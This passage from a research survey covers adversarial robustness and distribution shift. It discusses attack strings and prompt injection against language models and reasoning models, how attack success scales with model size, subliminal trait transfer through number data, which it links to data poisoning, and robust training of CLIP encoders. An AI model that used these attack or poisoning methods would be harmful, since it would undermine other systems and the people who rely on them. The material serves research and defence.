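### What the strings do inside a model

Two prompts can produce similar answers through different internal processing. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) makes this point about text edits in general, and the evidence on gibberish prompts is consistent with it. *Unnatural language processing* (2023) found that machine-generated prompts, which can do the same job as readable ones, activate different knowledge neurons (units that researchers associate with recalling facts) than natural language does.

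Attack strings resemble one another in the features they activate. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) listed the features that each string activated most and compared the lists using the Jaccard index. This index is the number of features two lists share divided by the number of distinct features across both. The average was 0.36 between strings made on different models and 0.09 between those strings and random text. If each list held 50 features, two attack strings would share about 26, while an attack string and a random text would share about 8. Strings from the same model family overlapped most.

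This is some evidence that the faults are not purely arbitrary, but the strings came from similar searches with a common aim, and they may share superficial properties such as odd punctuation. Comparing them with readable text that has the same effect would be more informative.

To measure how far a string overrides a request, Zhao and colleagues compared the model's last internal vector for the two together with its vectors for each alone. For their harmful strings with a recognisable style, the combined vector's correlation was above 0.8 with the string's vector and below 0.3 with the request's. A row of exclamation marks had almost no influence. The harmful strings therefore largely displaced the request, but a string that exploited a model-specific fault would do the same.

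### Larger models

Howe and colleagues tested whether larger models resist attacks better. They fine-tuned Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion, on classification tasks such as spotting spam, judging film reviews, and checking whether two passwords match. They counted how often an added string changed a correct answer. For each task they chose an attack strength that avoided success rates near 0% or 100%, so the figures compare models but don't measure how safe any of them is.

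On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference in comparing the lengths of two words. In the Qwen2.5 family, larger size gave some protection on film reviews but none on spam. Howe and colleagues conclude that size alone doesn't reliably protect a model. Larger Qwen2.5 models were steadily better at refusing harmful requests under attack, but the versions used in that test had received safety training.

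Extra effort by the attacker had a more regular effect. With ρ for the success rate and κ for the attacker's computation, the results roughly followed

log₁₀( ρ / (1 − ρ) ) = a · log₁₀ κ + b

The slope a measures how quickly the odds of a successful attack rise with the computation spent on it. If a were 0.5, four times the computation would double the odds. Howe and colleagues measured κ as a share of the computation used to pretrain each model, since every attack step takes more computation on a larger model. The slope was usually lower for larger models, but it hardly depended on size on the password and word-length tasks, and it rose with size for BEAST on the spam task.

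They also measured how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. When they plotted attack computation against training computation on logarithmic scales, the slope was below 1 for every model size they studied. With a slope of 0.5, for example, doubling the training computation would increase the computation the attacker needs by only 41%, so the attacker gains if both sides double their computation. But for the same amount of adversarial training computation, larger models took more computation to attack. If that trend continued, attack could eventually require more computation than defence. That is a long extrapolation from small classifiers, and it assumes that the defender knows the attack. Training against adversarial strings at the end of a text protected larger models well when the string came slightly earlier, but did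 not reliably protect any model when it came at the start.

### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer can let them write more. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether writing more helps two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, resist attacks, without training the models against those attacks. In the main experiment, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker wanted the model to answer 42, the right answer plus one, or the right answer times seven.

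For a fixed amount of attacker effort, the success rate tended towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. However, when the attacker wanted the model to output seven times the right answer, a little more reasoning at first made the attack more successful, probably because the model needed some computation to follow the attacker's instruction. In a factual task, the model answered a question from a web page that contained both the answer and planted instructions. More reasoning reduced the attack's success rate to zero in most settings.

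Longer reasoning helped less when the rules were vague. Attackers who reworded harmful requests succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to disagreement over which answers break the rules. Human attackers needed an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, but the averages for the three levels in between were almost the same, from 15.6 to 16.8. Attackers can also try to make the model reason less, and one prompt designed to do this worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview.

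*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), based partly on models that take images, proposes more generally that extra reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. It reports large gains in models that were already fairly robust, and recommends training on attacked data first. This suggests a limit to the arithmetic results, where the attacker left the problem intact, so the model could still work out the right answer. If an attack changes how the model interprets the problem, more reasoning may only build on the mistake.

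### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pick up a trait from training data that shows no visible sign of it, and called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Instruct a model, the teacher, to love an animal such as cats, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
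2. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining lists without showing it the instruction.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

In one of their tests, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. Skills can also pass from teacher to student. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters, then trained a student on its answers to unrelated instructions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%. A student trained the same way on an ordinary model's answers scored 26.6%.

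This resembles the training on relabelled images, where a network learned to recognise cats from pictures of dogs that another network had altered. In both experiments, a model learns something useful for the test from a signal that another model added and that people can't see. But the image networks started from new random weights, sometimes with a different design, and still classified real photographs, so the signal had to match a pattern in the photographs. Nothing in the world connects wolves with particular numbers, so a student probably learns the connection because it shares the teacher's internal quirks.

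A short calculation shows why a shared starting point would help. Suppose that the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount u, and let J describe how the outputs on number lists change with the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Ju. If the student takes one step of size η to reduce half the squared difference, its weights move by

η · JᵀJu

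The dot product of this movement with u is η‖Ju‖², which is never negative. The student therefore can't move away from the teacher, even though the data concern only numbers. A student that starts from other weights has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds.

The calculation assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but many teachers only receive an instruction. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests how to extend the calculation to these teachers. The instruction acts much like a fixed vector added to the teacher's activations, and the student learns to produce a similar vector.

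### How much the models must share

Early results suggested that preferences pass only between models with the same base. Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls passed between such models but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. For instance, 1.2% of the Qwen student's answers named cats after training, compared with 2.0% before.

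Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran many more tests on small models and found that transfer is much weaker without a shared base but doesn't disappear. They counted the students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did, and measured how much the probability of naming that animal rose.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them, in points |
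|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different training text | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo, different starting weights, same training text | 48% | 3.4 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

The medians leave out the unsuccessful students, so they overstate the typical effect. In OLMo, sharing the training text helped slightly more than sharing the starting weights, which the calculation above doesn't explain. Part of the signal may come from associations that separate models learn from similar text.

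Counting how often each number appears can sometimes reveal part of the signal that a reader misses. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order. In Pythia, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained, but in OLMo only 5% to 36% did. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier work in which shuffling the numbers destroyed the signal, so what carries the signal probably varies between models. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a finding that transfer depends mostly on the few tokens where teachers with different traits would choose differently.

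The effect is also fragile. The wolf preference reached 50.4% only when Nief and colleagues tested the student with the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) that it had seen in training. Without a system prompt, it stayed at about 13%. They found no effect when they updated all the weights instead of using LoRA, a common shortcut that adds a small correction to the weights, and concluded that LoRA causes the effect. Tang and colleagues did get transfer while updating all the weights of a small Pythia model, so LoRA isn't necessary in general. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a related trait sometimes increases more in the student than the teacher's own trait does.

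*Subliminal Learning as a Byproduct of Superposition* (2025), a work-in-progress post, compares subliminal learning to adversarial examples and proposes that superposition causes both. In its toy networks, students learned the hidden features only when the features overlapped. But the post varied the overlap by changing how sparse the data was, so the overlap and the data changed together, as in Gorton and Lewis's experiment.

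Subliminal learning changes a model's weights, whereas an adversarial perturbation changes only the input, so the two are different even if they have a common cause. In subliminal learning, the test question is also ordinary, and no one has searched for numbers that raise a loss. Someone could deliberately publish data that causes subliminal learning to give other people's models a trait, but that would be data poisoning, an attack on training.

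## Tests under distribution shift without an attacker

In 2019, two critics of the paper by Ilyas and colleagues argued that its main claim was a special case of a view that researchers on distribution shift already accepted, that models are unreliable because they use superficial correlations. These are patterns that predict the label in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. An attacker can break them, but so can a change of weather or camera. The critics cited networks that reached 50% accuracy on ImageNet using only fine detail, in filtered images that looked plain grey to people. They also warned that training against small perturbations can make other failures worse. Adversarial training had made one network more robust to changes in fine detail but had lowered its accuracy on foggy images from 85.7% to 55.3%.

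Engstrom and colleagues replied that the fine-detail result supported their own view, since it shows again that models use predictive signals that people can't interpret. They agreed that models should withstand much more than small pixel changes. But they thought the critics overstated how widely researchers had accepted that sensitivity to noise results from using predictive signals. Most had regarded it as a defect that better models would lose.

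The critics' argument is plausible, but failures under attack and under distribution shift can have the same general explanation without involving the same signals. If they do involve the same signals, making a model rely less on one of those signals should reduce both kinds of failure. Robustness to attack and robustness to shift should also be correlated across many models.

### Accuracy beyond the trend

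Models that do well on ordinary photographs usually do better on unusual ones too, so a good score on shifted data may only reflect general accuracy. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) introduced effective robustness to separate the two. The researchers tested 204 models and fitted a trend to those without special robustness training. For a model f,

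effective robustness = accuracy of f on shifted data − β( accuracy of f on the original test )

where β is the shifted accuracy that the trend predicts. The trend is close to a straight line if both accuracies are plotted as logits, the logarithm of the odds of a right answer.

Suppose a shift halves the odds of a correct answer. A model with 75% accuracy on the original test has odds of 3 to 1, so the trend predicts odds of 1.5 to 1, or 60% accuracy, on the shifted test. If the model scores 68%, its effective robustness is 8 percentage points.

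A positive value doesn't mean that a change in training was worthwhile. Suppose the same model had scored 84% and 72% before the change. It would have started on the trend, so the change would have added 8 points of effective robustness but lowered accuracy on the shifted data by 4 points. The 2020 study therefore also reports relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy itself. Few models improved on both measures, and none improved a lot on both.

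The measure also assumes that the original test is closer to the training data than the shifted test is. That is true of a network trained on ImageNet and tested first on ImageNet photographs and then on sketches. But a model trained on images from the whole web may have learned from sketches as well as photographs, and it can then score far above the trend without generalising to anything new. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) similarly notes that calling the original test "in-distribution" is natural only when the training data come from the same distribution.

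### How CLIP left the trend

In 2021, OpenAI compared CLIP with a ResNet-101 that had the same accuracy on ImageNet. The ResNet became much less accurate as the test images became less like ImageNet, while CLIP stayed fairly accurate. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) points out that outsiders couldn't check how much CLIP's training images overlapped with the test images, because OpenAI had not released the training data.

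*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) found that changing the size of a training set without changing its composition affected accuracy but not effective robustness. This ruled out the number of training images as the cause of CLIP's robustness. According to *Interpreting CLIP* (2023), other evidence suggested that the cause was the diversity of the images rather than the use of captions. But a diverse collection from the web may also contain the test images, or others much like them.

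In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this by retraining CLIP. They combined about 200 million captioned web images with the ImageNet training set. For each drawing in the ImageNet-Sketch test set, they found the most similar ImageNet training image and removed every web image that was even more similar to the drawing, 8.3 million in all.

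| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet photographs | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, all images | 68.7% | 50.2% |
| CLIP, near matches to the sketches removed | 68.3% | 44.8% |
| Trend for models trained on ImageNet | 68.3% | about 14% |

Near matches therefore account for only about 5 of the 36 points by which CLIP exceeded the trend. Copies matter even less, since only 3.1% of the sketches had a near duplicate in the web data.

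This method keeps any sketch that doesn't closely resemble a test image. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to separate photographs from drawings, paintings and other renditions. Even after the 2023 study had removed near matches to six test sets, at least 6.4% of the remaining images, or about 12 million, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on 57 million natural images, with renditions filtered out, did markedly worse on renditions. The researchers conclude that training on web data creates only an illusion of generalisation to new domains.

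"Illusion" seems too strong, because the two results are compatible. CLIP seems to need some sketches in its training data, but not close matches for the test sketches. It may combine what it learned about dogs from photographs with what it learned about sketches from drawings of other things. This is real but limited generalisation. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that such generalisation can fail when the training drawings show some of the classes that are possible answers in the test, and that a wider variety of classes reduces the problem.

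### Distortions that the web doesn't contain

Older robustness tests are less informative for models trained on web data, because that data already contains many blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six distortions that rarely occur online and asked models to sort the distorted pictures into 16 broad classes. One distortion rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of small unrelated images with similar colours. Another pastes patches of other images over the picture.

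A large vision transformer first trained as part of a CLIP model scored 99.8% on the undistorted pictures. It scored 88.2% when the brightness varied in a checkerboard pattern, but only 45.2% on the mosaics and 24.6% with pasted patches. After further training on the same distortions, it reached 67.4% with the patches and more than 80% on each of the others, so the distorted pictures still contain enough information for much better scores.

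The researchers also tested 19 people, who had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture. The best models matched or beat the best person on most distortions, but people did better than every model on the strongest version of a distortion that breaks the picture into bent vertical lines. The comparison slightly favours the models, because the best in each condition is chosen from 58 models but only 19 people. People and models also tended to fail on different pictures. Their agreement ranged from 0 to 0.4, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means identical mistakes. High accuracy on distorted pictures therefore doesn't show that a model recognises objects as people do. The researchers suspect that the models also use the background.

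### The April 2026 audit

Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, tested 22 vision-language models on images that contain no pixel-level perturbation but are hard for models to interpret. The models included standard CLIP, versions of CLIP with adversarial training ("robust CLIP"), BLIP2, and SigLIP2, a newer encoder that also learns from captions. The audit used four main sets of images:

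| Test set | Images | How they were chosen |
|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 | 1,000 photographs of objects with a misleading word attached | People attached the words |
| ImageNet-typo | ImageNet photographs with a wrong class name added | Software added the words |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 unaltered photographs | Kept only if ResNet-50 networks failed on them |
| LangAdv | Generated pictures of ten kinds of animal | A search for image descriptions that cause errors |

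Standard CLIP was 38.25% accurate on LangAdv, where guessing would score 10%. Robust CLIP scored 34.17% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on RTA-100, lower than standard CLIP on both, although the two groups had comparable accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. SigLIP2 was the most accurate on nearly every set.

Two of the test sets that Jia and colleagues describe as natural conditions were built from known failures. ImageNet-A contains only pictures that a particular kind of network misclassified. For LangAdv, a genetic algorithm tried descriptions such as "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day", gave them to an image generator, and kept those whose pictures most often fooled a classifier. This is an attack under a different constraint, much like the optimised wrinkles that Hu and colleagues used. Scores on these two sets show that such failures exist and allow comparisons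 between models, but they don't estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use.

Jia and colleagues also tested the models on outlining objects and answering questions about pictures. SigLIP2 again did best, but these results are weaker evidence about the encoders because the researchers attached different components to each one. For question answering, they paired CLIP with an older type of text model and SigLIP2 with Gemma 2, a modern language model, so SigLIP2's advantage on this task may come partly from Gemma 2.

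### Whether the change in features explains the errors

The audit also used sparse autoencoders to compare the features that ordinary and difficult images activate. ImageNet images mostly activated strong features that respond to many classes. Images from RTA-100, ImageNet-A and LangAdv activated many more features that are rarely active and respond to only a few classes. Jia and colleagues conclude that difficult images fragment the model's features, and that this explains the loss of accuracy.

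The evidence shows only that the two changes occur together. It compares whole data sets, so it doesn't show whether the unusual features are more active on the images the model gets wrong. The number of classes could also produce part of the pattern. The audit uses entropy to measure how evenly a feature's activity is spread over the labels. A feature that responds equally to every class has the maximum entropy, which is about 6.9 (ln 1,000) on ImageNet but only about 2.3 (ln 10) on the ten animals in LangAdv. If the researchers calculated entropy from each data set's own labels, the same feature could look much more specialised on LangAdv without behaving any differently.

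A better test would compare right and wrong answers within one data set, then suppress the unusual features and see whether accuracy recovers. The audit made one such intervention by masking single attention heads, the units that pass information between image patches. In CLIP, this changed accuracy by more than 15% in some cases. Certain heads responded strongly to the text in pictures with misleading words, but the researchers found no consistent pattern for ImageNet-A or LangAdv. Some of CLIP's errors on text in images therefore probably have an identifiable source inside the encoder, but the cause of its other errors remains unknown.

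### Predicting failures from reliance on a cue

Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, provide stronger evidence about causes because they change one cue at a time. They asked 40 open vision-language models whether a given object was in a picture. To measure reliance on the scene, they erased the object from a photograph and left the things that usually appear with it. A model that relies on the scene will still say that a desk has a keyboard after the keyboard is erased. As a control, they asked about an unrelated object that was also absent from the edited photograph. They measured reliance as the difference between the two error rates, so errors caused by damage from the editing largely cancel out.

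They measured reliance on text in a similar way, by pasting a wrong word onto one version of the picture and the right word onto the other. These measurements predicted which models would fail on photographs with real stickers, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across nine models not used to design the method. Reliance on the scene also predicted which models would report missing objects in unedited photographs, even after the researchers adjusted for some models' general tendency to answer yes.

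To predict a model's error in a new setting with one misleading cue, they calculate

error on the original questions + reliance × share of questions where the cue misleads

Suppose model A has an original error of 10% and a reliance of 0.5, while model B has 15% and 0.2. If the cue misleads in 10% of questions, the predicted errors are 15% for A and 17% for B. If it misleads in half of them, they are 35% and 25%, so B becomes the better choice. In a test with new photographs from two collections, where most questions were misleading, choosing a model by predicted error instead of original error lowered the error from 30.4% to 18.8%. This method gave no such gain on a third collection, COCO, although Mohammad and Younis had predicted one.

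A model that resists one cue may still be vulnerable to another. Across 18 models, reliance on text and reliance on the scene had a rank correlation of −0.34, with a confidence interval that included zero. LLaVA-1.5 seemed to resist stickers because it couldn't read the words on them. In one comparison, misleading text in the picture changed the answer of Qwen2.5-VL-3B but not that of LLaVA-1.5-7B. A misleading hint in the written question changed the LLaVA model's answer but not the Qwen model's.

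Some evidence also suggests that reducing reliance on such cues helps. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) trained a robot-control model to depend less on incidental features of the scene. The robot completed 69.1% of its tasks across four kinds of visual change, 11.4 percentage points more than with the best competing model, although the competing model did better when the background or lighting changed. A comparison model trained on the same altered images with the ordinary objective did worse on all four, so the extra variety in the images doesn't account for the whole gain.

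### Reworded questions and altered numbers

For text, distribution shift includes new wording, a different layout, altered numbers and unfamiliar subjects. It also includes random typing errors, which made Qwen worse at maths problems. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) notes that benchmarks for vision-language models rarely vary the prompt systematically, so their scores don't show whether a model can handle ordinary paraphrases. It also describes tests where editing a number in a chart or changing an object's colour changes the correct answer, but often not the model's answer. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) adds that most tests of these models examine perception rather than whether distracting content in a picture disrupts their reasoning.

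Average accuracy can hide sensitivity to wording. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly under each of two wordings. It may fail on the same questions both times, or on entirely different ones, in which case it answers only 60% of all questions correctly under both wordings. Testers should report the share of questions the model answers correctly under every wording, as well as the average accuracy.

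Altered maths problems help to detect contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training text. A model that has memorised the answers should do worse when the numbers change. But a lower score doesn't prove memorisation, since larger numbers can make the arithmetic harder. Testers can draw the new numbers from the same range as the old ones, and compare the drop in score with that of models trained before the benchmark was published.

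Effective robustness helps to interpret the result. In the earlier illustration, a shift halves the odds of a right answer. If memorisation raises a model's score on the original problems from 75% to 80%, the trend predicts 67% on the altered ones. The model still scores 60%, so its effective robustness is about −7 points. Contamination of the altered test instead makes the model look unusually robust, which was the concern about CLIP and the sketches. Such contamination is more likely once an altered test is public, because developers may include it in later training data.

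### Whether one kind of robustness predicts the other

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison of adversarial robustness with robustness to distribution shift, tested 326 image classifiers on adversarial attacks, on common corruptions such as blur, and on new domains such as sketches. It divided each score by the model's accuracy on clean images. Robustness to attacks had no statistically significant rank correlation with robustness to corruptions or to new domains, which contradicts earlier studies that used fewer and older models.

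Comparisons between matched groups of models suggest why. Each cell gives the share of clean accuracy that the models kept, first for standard models and then for the alternative:

| Alternative to the standard model | Under attack | Common corruptions | New domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 12% → 52% | 66% → 62% | 60% → 63% |
| Pretraining without labels, then fine-tuning | 16% → 24% | 67% → 73% | 58% → 73% |
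| Larger training set (transformers only) | 21% → 17% | 69% → 75% | 61% → 69% |
| Vision-language training | 18% → 10% | 62% → 60% | 56% → 100% |
| A modern training recipe with 600 epochs | 12% → 47% | 50% → 6% | 52% → 31% |

Pretraining without labels improved all three scores, while adversarial training clearly improved only robustness to attacks. Vision-language models did far better on new domains. They seemed to do worse under attack, but the evidence for that is weak. Their score of 100% doesn't mean that sketches are as easy for them as photographs, because their clean accuracy was lower and some of the shifted test sets have fewer classes.

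The last row is surprising enough to need checking. Ordinary classifiers usually keep almost no accuracy under a strong attack, so a network that keeps 47% without adversarial training may have a gradient that the attack couldn't follow. However, Hesse and colleagues report that AutoAttack led to very similar conclusions for the study as a whole.

The study also found that more accurate models tended to be more robust to attacks. This finding is compatible with the trade-off between accuracy and robustness described by Tsipras and colleagues, because larger models and better training methods can improve both scores even if the trade-off exists within one design. In the matched comparison, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 82% to 74%.

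One result is some evidence that the different kinds of robustness have a common cause. Models whose answers depended more on the object and less on the background were more robust to attacks, corruptions and new domains. This is consistent with the lack of correlation between the kinds of robustness, because two quantities can each have a correlation of 0.5 with a third and none with each other. But the result is only an association, and newer training methods might improve both object recognition and robustness for separate reasons.

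The critics of 2019 may therefore be right that both kinds of failure come from relying on signals that don't always hold, even though robustness to one doesn't predict robustness to the other. A faint texture, a word on a sticker and a familiar background are different signals, and training a model to rely less on one may not change its reliance on the others, or may even increase it. Robust CLIP's low scores on photographs with misleading words fit this explanation. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) describes a similar gap within distribution shift, where robustness to artificial changes doesn't necessarily carry over to natural ones. Running PGD on the models Mohammad and Younis tested would show whether reliance on visible cues also predicts vulnerability to perturbations people can't see.

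## Trials of robust training

Researchers can apply adversarial training to a large multimodal model's vision encoder alone, to the connected model from pixels to written answer, or to the language model, by training it against changes to its internal vectors. Each choice uses a different loss in the min-max objective.

For the encoder alone, with V for the encoder and θ for its weights, training solves

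minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over permitted δ of D( V(x + δ), target ) ]

D measures the mismatch between two vectors. The target is either the vector of a text label or the vector that the original encoder gives for the unaltered image. For the whole model, the loss is the improbability of the correct answer y, token by token, given the altered image and the question q:

L = −Σ log P( y(t) | earlier tokens of y, x + δ, q )

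For a language model, an attacker adds a perturbation r to the vectors h at some layer, so h + r replaces x + δ.

The attack takes up most of the computation in robust training, since each PGD step requires about as much as an ordinary training step. Attacking an encoder involves only a small part of the model, while attacking the written answer involves all of it, so most trials harden only the encoder.

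### Text labels or the original vectors

CLIP can sort pictures into classes it was never trained to separate, which researchers call zero-shot classification. It compares the image's vector with the vectors of captions such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. With cos for the cosine similarity between two vectors, T for the text encoder and τ for a fixed scale,

P(class i) = exp( τ · cos(V(x), T(i)) ) / Σ exp( τ · cos(V(x), T(j)) )

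According to the review *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), standard adversarial training destroys this ability because it breaks the match between image and text vectors. TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2022, puts the text back into the loss. It trains the encoder to give a perturbed picture of a dog a vector close to the caption for "dog" and far from the captions for other classes. *TIMA* (2024) describes the result of an attack with a margin, which is the similarity to the most confusing wrong class minus the similarity to the right one. If a perturbed picture of a dog has a similarity of 0.23 with "cat" and 0.20 with "dog", the margin is 0.03 and the model classifies the picture as "cat".

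TeCoA's loss depends only on the list of classes. An encoder can satisfy it while losing the dog's colour or the bench behind it, which a captioning model would need. FARE, the method of *Robust CLIP* (2024), uses no labels. It minimises the distance

‖ V(x + δ) − V₀(x) ‖²

where V₀ is the original CLIP encoder, which stays fixed. Because a model such as LLaVA learned to read CLIP's vectors, its developer can then replace the encoder without retraining the rest.

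*Robust CLIP* measured how much the vectors changed on ImageNet photographs, with a loss that is zero when an encoder reproduces CLIP's vectors on clean images. Both hardened encoders had trained at 4/255:

| Encoder | Loss on clean images | Loss under attack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.0 | 903.8 |
| TeCoA | 292.7 | 335.0 |
| FARE | 47.6 | 81.9 |

The comparison favours FARE because FARE was trained on nearly the same quantity that the comparison measures. It still shows how much training with labels changes an encoder's output, even on unaltered pictures.

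FARE trains the new encoder to reproduce CLIP's original vectors from evidence that an attacker can't reverse, which is difficult because those vectors presumably depend in part on non-robust features. If the faint texture of fur determined part of the original vector, the new encoder has to infer that part from the animal's shape. This should work when shape and texture are correlated and fail when fine texture is the only evidence.

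The ranking of methods depends on the training settings. *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that its text-based method, TGA-ZSR, had 3.41% lower clean accuracy than FARE but 23.84% higher robust accuracy. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) notes that TGA-ZSR was originally trained only on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 small images, and that the same settings gave worse results on ImageNet. It also notes that TeCoA was originally trained with two PGD steps at 1/255, and that ten steps and a different optimiser worked better. A low score for TeCoA or FARE in a later paper may therefore reflect the settings more than the training target.

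### Adding captions to the loss

Newer methods often combine the two targets. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) distinguishes methods that match the original model's vectors, as FARE does, from those that match its predictions, such as PMG-AFT, and describes one that does both. In July 2026, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, added full captions to FARE's target. Their method, DAFT, minimises

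max( cos(v, wrong caption) − cos(v, right caption) + 0.2, 0 ) + 0.5 · ‖ v − V₀(x) ‖²

where v is the vector of the perturbed image. The wrong caption is the one in the batch of 64 that v resembles most. The first term reaches zero only when the right caption leads by 0.2.

The researchers trained every method on COCO, a set of captioned everyday photographs, with ten PGD steps at 4/255. They tested classification on 11 other data sets with two gradient attacks from AutoAttack. To test captioning and question answering, they put each encoder into LLaVA-1.5-7B and attacked the whole model. They scored captions with CIDEr, which measures how many words and phrases a caption shares with human-written captions of the same picture. CIDEr gives more weight to phrases that are rare across the data set, and good models can score above 100.

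| Encoder | Classes, clean | Classes, 4/255 | Captions, clean | Captions, 4/255 | Answers, clean | Answers, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 76.4% | 0.0% | 102.4 | 3.1 | 55.3% | 0.4% |
| TeCoA | 40.4% | 16.5% | 64.7 | 20.9 | 43.0% | 21.3% |
| PMG-AFT | 40.1% | 16.8% | 66.1 | 20.0 | 42.5% | 20.9% |
| FARE | 58.3% | 21.6% | 82.7 | 30.6 | 48.1% | 23.6% |
| DAFT | 57.4% | 23.0% | 80.8 | 32.7 | 47.5% | 24.5% |

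Every hardened encoder performs far better than CLIP under attack but clearly worse on unattacked inputs. DAFT leads FARE by one to two points, but the tables give only one figure per method, so another training run might change that lead. At 8/255, FARE's question-answering accuracy fell to 15.2%, below TeCoA's 16.0%, while DAFT's was 16.6%.

Most of DAFT's robustness comes from its vector term, the older of its two terms. At 2/255, the vector term alone gave 37.7% robust accuracy on classification, the caption term alone gave 33.7%, and the two together gave 38.9%. Wang and colleagues also report that replacing captions with class labels lowers the combined score to 26.5%, and conclude that captions are the better supervision. But the three scores they list for class labels are identical to PMG-AFT's, which suggests that they come from PMG-AFT. If so, the comparison changes two things at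 once, because PMG-AFT also matches predictions instead of vectors. COCO pictures also usually show several objects, so a single label describes them poorly.

In another control, the wrong caption was the one that v resembled least, and robust accuracy on classification was 0.2%. The researchers attribute this to a caption term that is too easy to satisfy, but the vector term alone should have produced about the same robustness as FARE, unless they left it out of this run.

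The robustness looks real, since DAFT's classification accuracy falls steadily as the perturbation budget grows, from 57.4% to 38.9% at 2/255 and 23.0% at 4/255, as it should when the attack can follow the gradient. The drops in accuracy on clean images suggest that the encoders lost fine detail. On STL-10, a set of ordinary objects, FARE kept 93.4% accuracy, compared with CLIP's 99.5%. On EuroSAT, which has satellite pictures of ten kinds of land, accuracy fell from CLIP's 63.1% to 10.1%, no better than guessing. Accuracy on questions about text in pictures fell from 45.3% to 26.4%. Training that removed useful but fragile features would produce this pattern. However, COCO contains everyday scenes, so training on it could also have damaged the encoder's handling of satellite pictures for reasons unrelated to robustness.

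### Hardening only the first layers

In *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (March 2026), Nie, Zhang and colleagues tested which layers make a hardened encoder robust. They started with ordinary CLIP and replaced its parts with FARE's, one at a time from the input onwards. Replacing only the first layer, which turns image patches into vectors, raised robust accuracy on Caltech-256, a set of object photographs, from zero to 55.0% at 4/255. Adding FARE's first attention module raised it to 80.7%, and later layers added little. On photographs of flowers, which FARE had not been trained on, the later layers reduced both clean and robust accuracy.

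The first layer of FARE, an adversarially trained version of CLIP, amplifies coarse patterns and damps fine ones. The output of its first attention module barely changes with the image. The average cosine similarity between the module's outputs for a photograph and for a plain white image was 0.95, compared with 0.37 in CLIP. These results are fairly direct evidence that adversarial training reduces a model's use of fine detail, although not all fine detail is fragile and some coarse patterns may be fragile too.

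Their method, R-Adapt, imitates these two changes and freezes all of CLIP's weights. It blurs the image slightly and replaces the output h of the first attention module with

h′ = αA + βh

where A is a fixed array of numbers. In the strongest version, R-Adapt+, α is 0.8, β is 0.2, and A comes from training on 2,000 perturbed ImageNet images. Information about the picture still reaches later layers through a connection that bypasses the module. The table gives average accuracy on 16 data sets. APGD is a more recent form of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

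| Method | Clean | PGD, 4/255 | APGD, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
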